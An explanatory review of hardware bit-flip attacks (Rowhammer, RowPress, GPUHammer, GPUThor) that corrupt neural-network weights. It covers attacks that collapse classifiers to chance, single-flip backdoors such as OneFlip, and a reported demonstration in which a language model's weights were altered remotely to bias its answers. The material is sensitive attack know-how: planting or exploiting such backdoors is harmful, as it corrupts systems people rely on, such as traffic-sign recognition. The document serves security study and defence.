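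In the chains for VGG-16, more than 70% of the chosen bits flipped from 1 to 0, whereas all the harmful FP32 flips that Hong and colleagues recorded went from 0 to 1. A chip whose weak cells mostly flip from 1 to 0 might therefore be nearly useless for attacking an FP32 network but well suited to attacking its quantised version.

To estimate how well the attack would work on less vulnerable memory, the team randomly discarded most of the recorded weak cells and repeated the search. With only one cell in a thousand remaining, the attack still reduced the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 to about chance, but not that of VGG-16. ResNet-20's accuracy was 15.75% after the attack with one cell in a hundred, and the attack failed with one in a thousand. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, which occupy few memory pages and so give an attacker few bits to choose from.

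### RowPress: keeping a row open

RowPress is a related effect in which an attacker keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it many times. The 2014 Rowhammer study reported no bit flips from holding a row open, but it used older DDR3 chips, and both effects grow worse as memory cells shrink. Defences that count how often a row is opened may fail to detect RowPress, because the attacker opens the row only rarely.

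In *Compromising the Intelligence of Modern DNNs*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two effects on one Samsung DDR4 chip. They mounted the chip on a test board, recorded its weak cells, and used those records to restrict a software search for damaging bits. The attacker again knew the network's weights. They did not attack a running computer, so the experiment provides no data on crashes or failed attempts.

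The team tested ten image classifiers and one speech network, all with 8-bit weights. Reducing their accuracy to chance level took 8 to 45 bit flips with RowPress and 26 to 143 with Rowhammer. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 75.8% to about 0.1% after 10 RowPress flips or 26 Rowhammer flips. DeiT-T, a small version of a newer type of classifier called a vision transformer, required the most flips with both methods.

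RowPress worked better than Rowhammer because it produced up to 20 times as many flips in the same time, which gave the search more cells to choose from. The two effects flipped almost entirely different cells, with an overlap of less than 0.5%, and tended to flip them in opposite directions. A module that resists one may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

Comparing these results with the earlier ones shows how much a real chip restricts an attacker. The "any bit" column assumes that every bit of the network can flip. Its values are the Bit-Flip Attack's median for the two larger networks and a calculation by Yao and colleagues for ResNet-20.

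| Network | Flips needed if any bit can flip | DDR3, Rowhammer (Yao and colleagues) | DDR4, Rowhammer (Zhou and colleagues) | DDR4, RowPress (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 21 | 36 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 23 | 35 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 23 | 26 | 10 |

For the two larger networks, restricting the search to cells that Rowhammer can flip raised the number of flips two- or threefold. This is a modest increase, provided the attacker can carry out every step of the attack. Small differences in the table mean little, because the searches are approximate and each team trained its own copy of ResNet-20. That network needed 20 flips when the search could choose any bit and 8 when it was restricted, although a perfect search would never need more flips with a free choice of bits.

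The RowPress figures are the furthest from a practical attack. Zhou and colleagues turned off refresh, and in their worked example a row stays open for about 42 milliseconds. A working computer normally issues refresh commands every few microseconds and must close open rows to carry them out, so an attacker could not keep a row open for that long.

### Flips in program code

A classifier's weights sit in the same memory as the instructions the computer uses to multiply and add them. Two teams found that a single bit flip in the instructions could do as much damage as a long series of bit flips in the weights.

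Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, attacked a mathematics library that popular machine-learning software uses to multiply matrices. The bit flip they used reverses a condition in the code, so the program takes the wrong path. The attacker has to know which library the victim uses but needs no information about the network. Before the attack, the researchers tested the possible flips in software and rejected those that caused warnings or crashes.

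One attack targeted a computer with an Intel i7-10700 processor and an 8-gigabyte Apacer DDR4 module. A single bit flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 0.00%. On a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 92.36% to 0.71%, below the 2.33% expected from random guessing.

In the traffic-sign test, the network probably gave the same answer for every picture. Its score of 0.71% corresponds to 90 of the 12,630 test images, and because the classes differ in size, always naming one of the rarer signs could produce it. This cannot explain the zero on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the test images, so a constant answer would score above zero. Li and colleagues attribute the zero to the flip changing the program's behaviour in the same way every time, so that a previously accurate network is always wrong.

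Chen, Liu and colleagues studied compiled networks in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025). Specialized compilers translate a network into a self-contained program that runs efficiently on a particular processor. The program's code then contains the network's structure, including the order of its calculations and where it stores intermediate results. A single bit flip in this code can make the program skip part of a layer or write its results to the wrong place.

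The team examined 15 compiled classifiers and one compiled image generator. They searched in software for code bits that, if flipped, would reduce a classifier to guessing or badly distort the generator's pictures, without causing a crash. They found an average of 16,599 such bits per program, between 0.5% and 7.5% of the code bits examined. About 60% of the flips were from 0 to 1. Quantised networks were no safer, because the flips changed the code rather than the weights.

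The attacker in this study knew the target network's structure but not its weights. The team trained stand-in networks with the same structure on random noise and listed the bits that were vulnerable in all of them. About 70% of these bits were also vulnerable in the target, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits. Preparing the list took an average of 41 hours per program, but an attacker can reuse it against any network with the same structure and compiler.

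Chen and colleagues then hammered nine of the 16 programs on a computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor and an 8-gigabyte Samsung DDR4 module. In the 256 megabytes they tested, 17,366 cells were weak, or about eight per million. They attacked each program five times. Of the 45 runs, 32 succeeded with the first flip, 43 within three, and all within four. The runs needed 1.4 flips on average, and none crashed the program.

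The nine programs were all classifiers with ten classes. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 10.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and from 99.1% to 11.2% for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A quantised version of ResNet-50 fell from 86.9% to 9.6% after an average of 1.6 bit flips, fewer than the 23 flips in the weights that Yao and colleagues needed to break the ImageNet version.

### Accepting any flip in the right region

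The attack by Abumandour and colleagues, published in November 2026, again targets a network's stored numbers but does not require flipping exact bits. Quantised models keep a small share of their numbers in a more precise format. In image classifiers, these are mainly the biases, constants that the network adds to its sums. Biases are often stored as 32-bit integers, and flipping one of the upper bits can change a sum far more than any flip in an 8-bit weight.

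In an 8-bit ResNet-18, one random bit flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. Quantised networks tolerate random errors mostly because the sensitive numbers take up so little memory that a random flip rarely hits them.

The team tested five image classifiers, one speech recogniser and four language models on an Intel server. Its two 8-gigabyte Samsung DDR4 modules had target row refresh, a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The attacker knew each network's structure but not its weights, and had no test data. The attack took between 24 and 32 seconds, not counting preparation, and fewer than 3% of attempts crashed the program.

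Nine of the ten models ended at about chance level. The exception was ResNet-50, whose median accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common class. The accuracy of MobileNetV1, which decides whether a picture contains a person, fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, no better than random guessing.

Success depended on how many vulnerable pages the attacker prepared. With 32 pages, an average of 2 to 14 flips reached the sensitive numbers of the six smaller networks. With four pages, three of those networks received no flips in more than half of the attempts.

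Because the new attack can use any bit flip in the right region, it also depends less on memory with many weak cells. In a simulation with 0.01 weak cells per million, DeepHammer and two other attacks that target exact bits never reduced a network's accuracy to chance level, whereas the new attack did so in up to 84% of runs.

### Which computers the tests cover

The experiments show that a program without special privileges can ruin a classifier running on the same computer, through either DDR3 or DDR4 memory. The more recent attacks don't require the network's weights or a long series of bit flips.

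The success rates are harder to generalise. Four teams each hammered a single complete computer with one or two memory modules. In the records that Hong and colleagues used, the number of suitable cells varied sixteenfold between configurations, and the share of successful runs ranged from 4% to 96%. The later studies all used memory with many weak cells, so their near-perfect results describe those machines rather than computers in general.

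The attackers also had hours to examine the memory they would attack, could repeat the process whenever necessary, and knew which software the victim used. All four computers had Intel processors and ran the networks on those processors, not on a graphics card or a specialised chip.

None of the experiments used DDR5, which has proved harder to attack in practice. Chen and colleagues tested only DDR4, but they expect their method to work on DDR5 once an attacker has a suitable way of causing bit flips. No team attacked a classifier on an embedded computer, the kind built into a larger device such as a car. Many embedded computers use LPDDR memory, which none of these experiments covered.

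## Attacks carried out on the memory of graphics processors

Most image networks run on graphics processors, chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. A separate graphics card keeps the networks' weights in its own memory, usually a type of DRAM called GDDR. Before the GPUHammer attack in 2025, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the memory of such a card. The closest precedent Lin and colleagues cite used the graphics processor built into a mobile chip, but it attacked the LPDDR3 memory which that processor shared with the rest of the device.

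### Why graphics memory seemed harder to attack

An attacker needs to know which addresses lie in the same memory bank. On an ordinary computer, software with administrator rights can read the physical addresses of its data, and researchers have used these addresses to work out the memory layout of many systems. NVIDIA's cards hide physical addresses even from an administrator.

Graphics memory is also slow to respond, taking about 300 nanoseconds per read compared with about 60 for an ordinary processor. The attacker has less time as well, because GDDR6, the memory on most of the cards tested so far, refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. On the card that Lin and colleagues attacked, the refresh window was about 23 milliseconds.

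Because of these delays, the simplest approach, a program that waits for each read to finish before starting the next, managed only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. That is well above the roughly 10,000 that can flip a bit in DDR4, but GDDR6 has a defence similar to target row refresh. Overloading that defence requires spreading the activations over many rows, which left too few on any single row to flip a bit.

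Lin and colleagues worked out the hidden layout from small differences in access time. This took about four hours per bank, and the layout stayed the same after a restart, so they only had to do it once.

The team overcame the slow reads by making many of them in parallel. Most of the 300 nanoseconds per read is spent sending the request across the large chip and back. The memory can open a new row about every 45 nanoseconds, so it sits idle while a lone request is on its way. Graphics processors are designed to keep many requests in progress at once, which allowed the team to reach about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. This was nearly seven times as many as before and close to the memory's limit of about 700,000.

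### Eight flips on one card

The team tested three NVIDIA cards: an RTX A6000 in a workstation, an RTX 3080 in a laptop and an A100 in the cloud. They hammered four banks on each card, for about 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight bit flips, at least one in each bank tested, and the other two cards produced none.

Four banks hold about 1% of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. If the rest of the card is similar, the same method would find roughly 770 weak cells in total, or about 16 per gigabyte. The DDR3 module that Yao and colleagues used for DeepHammer had about 150,000 per gigabyte.

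The other two cards may still be vulnerable, even though they showed no flips. Lin and colleagues suggest that the RTX 3080's memory chips may need more activations than the A6000's. The A100 uses a different kind of memory, HBM2e, whose built-in error correction could have hidden single flips. The team tested so few cards partly because manufacturers solder the memory in place. Researchers can swap memory modules in an ordinary computer, but Lin and colleagues point out that testing another sample of graphics memory means buying another card, which can cost thousands of dollars.

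The weakest cell on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations of a single row. The team describes this as close to the published minimum for DDR4, which is 10,000, but that figure counts activations on each of two rows, or 20,000 in total. By total activations, the A6000's memory was therefore easier to disturb than the DDR4 chips in the 2020 tests, even though its defences were switched on.

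The threshold also helps explain why the team found so few flips. After dividing the activations among many rows, they had only about 16,000 per refresh window for the row that caused the damage. All eight cells flipped at between 12,300 and about 16,000 activations. The team would have missed any cell that needed more, so the count of eight depends as much on the strength of the hammering as on the quality of the memory.

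### The test on five classifiers

Lin and colleagues then used four of the eight weak cells to attack five well-known ImageNet classifiers whose weights were stored in FP16. All four cells flip from 0 to 1, the harmful direction for floating-point weights. The attacking program and the classifier ran on the same A6000.

An FP16 weight takes up two bytes and always starts at an even-numbered byte, so moving the network in memory changes which weight each of the four cells damages but not which bit within it. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, where a flip multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. The other two lined up with fraction bits, where a flip changes a typical weight by at most about 6%.

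The table shows top-1 accuracy. The last column gives the lower of the two results for the fraction bits.

| Network | Before the attack | Top exponent bit, one cell | Top exponent bit, another cell | Fraction bits, lower result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
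| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

Flipping either of the two cells that held exponent bits could cut the five networks' average accuracy from about 71% to under 0.1%, while flipping the cells that held fraction bits had almost no effect. Hong and colleagues had predicted this pattern from simulations in 2019, and the attack reproduced it with real bit flips in a graphics card.

The accuracy drops of 56% to 80% reported in the paper's introduction are in percentage points. Every network ended at chance level, and AlexNet lost only 56 points because it started at 56.66%.

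The differences in accuracy between the ruined networks mean very little. Every accuracy the team reports is a multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000, so they almost certainly tested on 5,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet's standard validation set. ResNet50's two results of 0.08% and 0.02% would then correspond to four correct answers and one correct answer, while random guessing would get about five. The networks also did no better than chance when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the five highest-scoring ones. They scored between 0.34% and 0.66%, and guessing would give 0.5%.

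### The worst of 50 attempts

Each of these accuracies is the lowest from 50 attempts with the same cell and network. The team moved the network by a random distance in memory for each attempt, so that the flip landed on a different weight. ResNet50's fall from 80.26% to 0.08% is therefore the worst result for that cell, and a typical attempt may have done less damage.

The results for the fraction bits are more convincing because they show the worst case. Even the most harmful of 50 attempts lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points, or about four pictures, so an attacker whose only weak cells line up with the fraction bits would gain nothing by trying again.

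For one of the cells that hit the exponent, Lin and colleagues also show how the damage grew with the number of attempts. They took the largest relative accuracy drop so far for each network and averaged it across all five. The average was 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, so eight would take around five minutes.

The average drop of only 20% after two attempts is a little surprising, because Hong and colleagues found that between 40% and 50% of the weights in most networks were vulnerable. At that rate, two attempts should ruin about 70% of the networks, but one ruined network out of five would be enough to produce a 20% drop. The difference could easily be chance, since the average covers only five networks. It could also reflect the number format. Hong and colleagues studied FP32, where the same flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸,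 and some weights may be harmless when the factor is only 65,536. Either way, eight attempts is a rough guide to what an attacker would need.

The attack failed on FP32 versions of the networks because none of the available weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. An FP32 weight has 32 bits, so a randomly placed weak cell has a 1 in 32 chance of matching that bit, compared with 1 in 16 for FP16. It is unsurprising that none matched, since only a few cells were available. Lin and colleagues expected that a longer search would find a suitable one.

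### Sharing a graphics card with a stranger

The attack assumes that two cloud customers take turns on one graphics card. NVIDIA's software supports this arrangement, called time-slicing, and by default gives each customer a quarter of a second at a time. Each turn lasts about eleven refresh windows, and an attacker needs only one to flip a bit. The victim's weights stay in the card's memory between turns, next to the attacker's data.

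Besides time-slicing, NVIDIA offers a mode that divides a card's memory between customers so that no two use the same bank, and another that reserves a whole card for one customer. Lin and colleagues say that both prevent this attack. The danger is therefore limited to services that let strangers take turns on the same undivided memory. The team shows that common cloud software allows this, but gives no figures on how many services do it.

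The attack also depended on the memory manager, the software that assigns memory to each program. The victim's program used one that is popular for machine learning and reuses freed memory immediately, which gave the attacker considerable influence over where the weights were stored. NVIDIA's standard method waits longer before reusing memory, and the team left attacks on it for future work.

The attacker also has to find a weak cell before the victim loads the network, and must still be using the same card when that happens, because every card has different weak cells. At the 2025 rate, hammering the four banks took 120 hours and yielded two cells that could damage an FP16 network. The researchers had their own card and as much time as they wanted, but a cloud customer would have to pay for those hours and might be moved to another card.

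Error-correcting code (ECC) was switched off throughout. It would have repaired all eight flips, since each was the only one in its row. Some GPUs do run without ECC in practice. The A6000 comes with it off by default, and the team that later developed GPUThor, a stronger attack, rented three other GPU models from a cloud provider that had also left it off and didn't let customers turn it on.

The experiment shows that one program can ruin another program's classifier on a shared graphics card. Lin and colleagues ran both the attacking program and the victim program themselves, and did not attack a commercial cloud service.

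### More cards and many more flips in 2026

Until 2026, the published evidence of bit flips came from a single A6000. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A6000, and the later Ada generation. They concluded that bit flips are widespread in graphics memory. In *GeForge*, an attack presented at the same conference in May 2026, Wan also tested the RTX 3060, a consumer card. According to Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, GeForge produced 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000.

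The RTX 3060 belongs to the same generation as the RTX 3080, the laptop card on which the 2025 team found no flips. Consumer cards are therefore not immune as a group, although the RTX 3080 might be more resistant.

These attacks still found few flips compared with attacks on main memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind GPUHammer, reported the largest increase in flips. Earlier attacks on graphics cards activated all their rows about equally often, including decoys that served only to overload the memory's defence. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause the flips and activates them up to 110,000 times per refresh window, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer.

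The team ran both methods on four cards, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off.

| Card | Memory | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Fewest activations for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 22 | 57,247 | 12,300 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 658 | 94,389 | 15,800 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 19 | 18,756 | 13,600 |
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 23 | 18,192 | 12,400 |

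The memory was already vulnerable, but earlier attacks were too weak to reveal it. The number of activations needed for a first flip is a poor guide to how vulnerable a card is. Of the four cards, the A5000 needed the most activations for a first flip but had by far the most flips.

The GPUThor abstract reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks. That figure compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on the A6000, so it reflects both a better method and a different card. When both methods ran on the same card, GPUThor produced from 143 times as many flips on the A5000 to 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

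Measured by weak cells per gigabyte, graphics memory has quickly caught up with main memory as a target. The GPUThor paper covers the earlier attacks on the A6000 and, for comparison, one of the most effective attacks on DDR4. GPUBreach is another 2026 attack on the A6000.

| Attack | Memory | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
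| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | about 114,000 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | about 378,000 |
| Blacksmith | DDR4, highest result | 550,000 |

The A5000's rate works out to about 44 weak cells per million. The server on which Abumandour and colleagues reduced nine models' accuracy to about chance had 37.4 per million, and the desktop computer Chen and colleagues used had about eight. A shortage of weak cells therefore no longer makes these graphics cards harder to attack than those two computers.

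This weakens two of the limits on the 2025 attack. That attack failed on FP32 networks because none of the few weak cells it found lined up with the right bit. If the 57,247 weak cells found on the A6000 were spread evenly over all 32 positions, and half of them flipped from 0 to 1, about 900 would line up with the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight. The search for weak cells is also much faster. GPUThor found about one flip per second on the A5000, while GPUHammer needed 120 hours to find eight on the A6000.

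Attacks on quantised models may have become more realistic too. They usually need a chain of particular flips, which was practically impossible to produce with 16 weak cells per gigabyte. With hundreds of thousands, graphics memory has about as many possible flips to choose from as the DDR3 and DDR4 modules on which such attacks have worked. The GPUThor team did not test this, because it used its flips to take control of computers. It also overcame ECC on the A6000, though with far fewer usable flips.

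The cards named and confirmed as vulnerable are the RTX 3060 and the four in the GPUThor tests, all from the Ampere generation. Newer models such as the H100 and RTX 5090 have error correction inside their memory chips. In 2025, Lin and colleagues considered these newer cards unaffected for the time being, because the correction probably hides single bit flips. They warned that an attack causing several flips close together might get past it.

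### From one flip to control of the card's memory

The most serious attacks of 2026 target page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use, instead of targeting weights directly. A graphics card keeps these tables in the same memory as everything else. A flip in the right entry can give an attacker's program access to other programs' memory. Wan reports that GeForge needed only one flip to be able to read and change any data on the card.

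GDDRHammer and GeForge could also take over the computer's main memory, and with it the whole machine. According to Schneier, this worked only when the IOMMU was switched off, which is the default setting. The IOMMU is a hardware protection that limits which parts of main memory a graphics card can reach. GPUBreach took over the machine with the IOMMU on.

Control of the graphics card's memory is enough to corrupt a classifier, because the attacker can change any number of weights to any value. The number format and the position of the card's weak cells then no longer limit the damage. To gain this control, the attacker mainly needs a single weak cell that can corrupt a suitable page table entry. The attacker could plan a precise set of changes in advance and then write them directly into the network.

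These attacks also do not require two cloud customers to share a graphics card. *GPUThor* considers a second scenario, in which the attacker controls a program without special privileges on a machine used by a single customer. The attack could then start from any program allowed to use the card, including one the attacker has compromised by other means.

In October, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, on research by the security company Eclypsium that illustrates what direct access to a running model's weights makes possible. In one demonstration, the researchers changed a language model's weights remotely, and the model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Such changes can happen after the usual checks on a model's files are complete, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in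 International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

Eclypsium reached the weights without hammering the memory. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish news report (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker first needs access to either the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely or a data processing unit, a separate processor inside the server. Certain security settings must also be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and rewrite the machine's memory directly. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that any more graphics cards are vulnerable to Rowhammer, but it does show that someone who can write to a model's memory can change a particular answer.

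## Attacks that leave accuracy intact and misread only chosen images

Most of the attacks described so far reduce a classifier to guessing, which is easy to notice. A traffic-sign network that is normally right 91% of the time should recognise about nine out of ten test pictures of known signs. The chance that it recognises fewer than two is below one in 100 million, so ten pictures are enough to detect guessing.

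A network with a backdoor also passes an accuracy test, because the damage shows only when an image contains the trigger. Researchers therefore judge these attacks by both accuracy on ordinary images and the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

According to *One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), attacks on one chosen image are the stealthiest, because the attacker never has to alter a picture. But a car's camera almost never records exactly the same picture twice, so the backdoor is the more relevant threat to cars.

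### How one doubled weight creates a backdoor

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, a backdoor attack on FP32 networks that needs only one bit flip. The flip changes a weight in the network's last layer. This layer computes each class's score from a few hundred features of the picture, using a separate weight for each feature and class.

In the team's example, the flip raises one of the weights for the attacker's class from 0.75 to 1.5. The trigger is a pattern that raises this weight's input feature from 0.1 to 10. The table shows how much the product of the weight and the feature adds to the score of the attacker's class.

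| Picture | Before the flip (weight 0.75) | After the flip (weight 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (feature 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| With trigger (feature 10) | 7.5 | 15 |

For an ordinary picture, the flip adds 0.075 to one class's score, which rarely changes the answer. With the trigger, the changed weight contributes 15 to that score, enough to outweigh the other classes. The strong feature also raises the other classes' scores, but by less, because their weights for it are smaller.

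Accuracy survives because the change is small. This flip doubles a weight, whereas the flips that destroy an FP32 network multiply one by 2¹²⁸.

The example understates how much the attack depends on the flip, since the trigger alone would add 7.5. In a sample network that Li, Meng and colleagues released with the paper, the flip raises a weight from about 0.11 to 1.71. If the feature's value were 10, the weight's contribution would rise from about 1 to 17. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, a loss of three pictures in 10,000, and it classified every picture with the trigger as the attacker's class.

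### Results on traffic signs and other images

The team's test most relevant to driving used a VGG-16 network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. The attack reduced the network's accuracy by 0.16 percentage points from 90.85%, and the network assigned 99.35% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The last column of the table gives the success rate when the trigger is present but no bit has flipped.

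| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate | Trigger without flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

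A loss of 0.16 points on the traffic signs amounts to about 20 of the 12,630 test images. The attack also worked on a more accurate network, a version of VGG-16 better suited to small pictures. It lowered that network's accuracy by 0.02 points, from 96.09%, and had a success rate of 99.98%.

The trigger and the bit flip each have very little effect alone. On traffic signs, the model assigned 4.57% of pictures to the attacker's chosen class with only the trigger and 3.27% with only the flip, compared with about 2.3% by chance.

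The team also compared OneFlip with a pattern designed to push any picture towards a chosen class without changing the weights. This pattern worked 28.54% of the time on traffic signs and 56.28% of the time on ImageNet. The bit flip makes a single pattern work on nearly every picture.

These averages cover every class as the attacker's target, so they don't depend on picking a sign that was unusually easy to imitate. But they include only combinations of weight and trigger that had already worked on all 1,024 of the attacker's sample images. The 99.35% therefore measures how well a successful combination works on new images, not how often an attacker would find one. The traffic-sign network did have many candidates, and even the class with the fewest had 27 weights that the team considered suitable before testing them.

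### What the team did on real memory

The search for weights and triggers ran entirely in software, on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. It took about two hours for the traffic-sign network and three days for the ImageNet network. An attacker can do this work in advance on a separate computer.

The team hammered the memory of two desktop computers, one with 16 gigabytes of Samsung DDR3 and the other with 32 gigabytes of Hynix DDR4. They found 22,918 weak cells, split almost evenly between those that flip from 0 to 1 and those that flip from 1 to 0, and confirmed that the same cells still flipped after a restart. They report reproducing, on both types of memory, existing methods for placing a chosen weight on a weak cell and flipping it.

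The paper does not report how often the hammering succeeded, how long it took, or how accurate the network was afterward. The success rates in the table appear to come from networks that the team altered in software, and the material released for checking the results covers only that stage. There is therefore strong evidence that the right flip would create the backdoor, but much less about how reliably Rowhammer can produce that flip and no other.

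The number of weak cells also matters. OneFlip needs a flip from 0 to 1, and 11,660 of the recorded cells flip that way. If they were spread evenly over the 32,768 positions in a memory page, the chance that any of them, on either computer, matched a given bit would be only about 30%. An attacker with several suitable weights would have much better odds.

A companion attack, SOLEFLIP, extends the idea to quantised models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number images. Quantised weights cannot grow very large, but OneFlip had already shown that a backdoor doesn't need one that large.

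SOLEFLIP's supplementary material lists the same numbers of weak cells as the OneFlip paper, 11,660 that flip in one direction and 11,258 that flip in the other. The two papers therefore seem to share one set of memory measurements, and SOLEFLIP adds no independent evidence about hardware.

### Why simulated backdoors often fail on real chips

Before OneFlip, *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reported the first backdoor planted in a classifier by hammering real memory. It found that earlier, simulated backdoors were often unrealistic because they required many bit flips close together in memory.

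The team hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3 and found that about 0.036% of the cells could flip. They used an average of n = 34 weak cells per page of S = 32,768 bits, in a region of N = 32,768 pages. The chance that some page has weak cells at k chosen positions is then roughly

N × (n / S)ᵏ

when the result is small. For a single position, a match is practically certain. For two positions in the same page the chance is about 3%, and for three it is about 0.003%. The estimate counts cells that flip in either direction, so the real odds are lower still.

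An earlier attack called TBT needed 44 bit flips, all in one memory page, to plant a backdoor in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Its success rate in simulation was 95.43%. When Tol and colleagues allowed only flips that their memory hardware could produce, only one of the 44 remained and the success rate fell to 4.71%.

*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* identifies the same problem in earlier attacks on quantised vision transformers, which flipped bits less than 4 kilobytes apart. An attack that spaced its flips farther apart had a success rate above 90% with 50 flips.

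Tol and colleagues designed their own backdoor to flip no more than one bit per memory page, and it needed ten flips in ResNet-20. With the flips made in software, accuracy fell from 91.78% to 91.24% and the backdoor's success rate was 94.62%. With the flips made in memory, accuracy was 89.04% and the success rate was 92.67%. The paper's introduction gives the software figures as the results for the hammered network, but the abstract and detailed results support the lower figures.

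The method was more demanding on larger networks. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 1,475 flips, which would take about ten minutes at the team's rate of 400 milliseconds per flip. The success rate was 96.20%, but accuracy fell from 76.13% to 68.94%.

### When hammering flips other bits too

OneFlip needs only one bit flip, but hammering a page can also flip its other weak cells. Fei's *ROBBIN*, published in August 2026, is the most direct test of this problem. The team repeated OneFlip on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers and found weak cells in 7.1% of the first module's pages, 36.7% of the second's and 60.9% of the third's.

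The results were much worse than in the original paper. A ResNet-20 that started at 90.21% accuracy did well on the first module, but fell to 77.7% on the second and 64.2% on the third. The attack success rates on those two modules were 83.2% and 66.7%. A VGG-16 that started at 93.34% fell to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules. Losses this large would show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

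For ResNet-20, memory with fewer weak cells was better for the attacker, because a backdoor requires one suitable cell with few others around it. This reverses the pattern in attacks that destroy accuracy, where extra flips usually don't hinder the attacker.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Fei's team gave every method a 10-by-10-pixel trigger in the corner of the picture, whereas OneFlip normally shapes its own trigger. They also hammered each page for 500 refresh cycles so that its weak cells would flip predictably. A more careful attacker might cause fewer unplanned flips, as Yao and colleagues did on DDR3. Still, the original OneFlip paper contains no accuracy figures from hammered memory that could contradict these results.

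*ROBBIN*'s own backdoor, which allows for these extra flips, kept its success rate close to 90% on all three modules. It needs far more than one flip. The 8-bit networks received between 70 and 434, spread over 13 to 48 pages. They also lost about two to eight percentage points of accuracy, so the backdoor was less well hidden than OneFlip's software results suggest it could be.

Part of *ROBBIN*'s success comes from its trigger patch. On ResNet-20, the patch without any bit flips caused 62% of images to be classified as the attacker's class in the 8-bit version and 49% in the FP32 version. The bit flips account for the remaining 30 to 40 percentage points of the success rate. So an attack success rate means little without the rate for the trigger alone. For OneFlip, that rate was below 5% on traffic signs.

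The method also worked on a larger network, an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a success rate of 97.7% and a 3.9-point loss of accuracy. The trigger covered about a tenth of the picture, which is a large area for something an attacker would have to place on a road.

### From a digital pattern to a real sign

In all of the traffic-sign tests of OneFlip, Li, Meng and colleagues added the trigger digitally to photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, not to physical signs, so the network received it exactly as they had designed it. On a road, a camera would have to capture the trigger at varying distances and angles, in changing light and often with some blur.

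OneFlip's trigger seems poorly suited to these conditions. It may spread faintly over the whole picture, and the team adjusted it to be hard to see, which also weakened its effect on the network. Even if a faint pattern works in a digital file, it could easily disappear when a camera photographs it from a moving car. A bolder version might survive, but the team did not test one on a physical object.

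*SecurityWeek*'s article *OneFlip* gave the example of a car that mistakes a stop sign for a minimum-speed sign. The example illustrates what a backdoor could do, but no experiment in the paper showed this happening to a car.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested a related physical attack, using altered traffic signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from several distances and angles. When the attacker knew the network, close to 80% of the attempts succeeded. The attack changed only the picture and left the network's weights intact, so it was not a backdoor. It shows that a printed pattern can still work when photographed, although the prints were much smaller than real signs.

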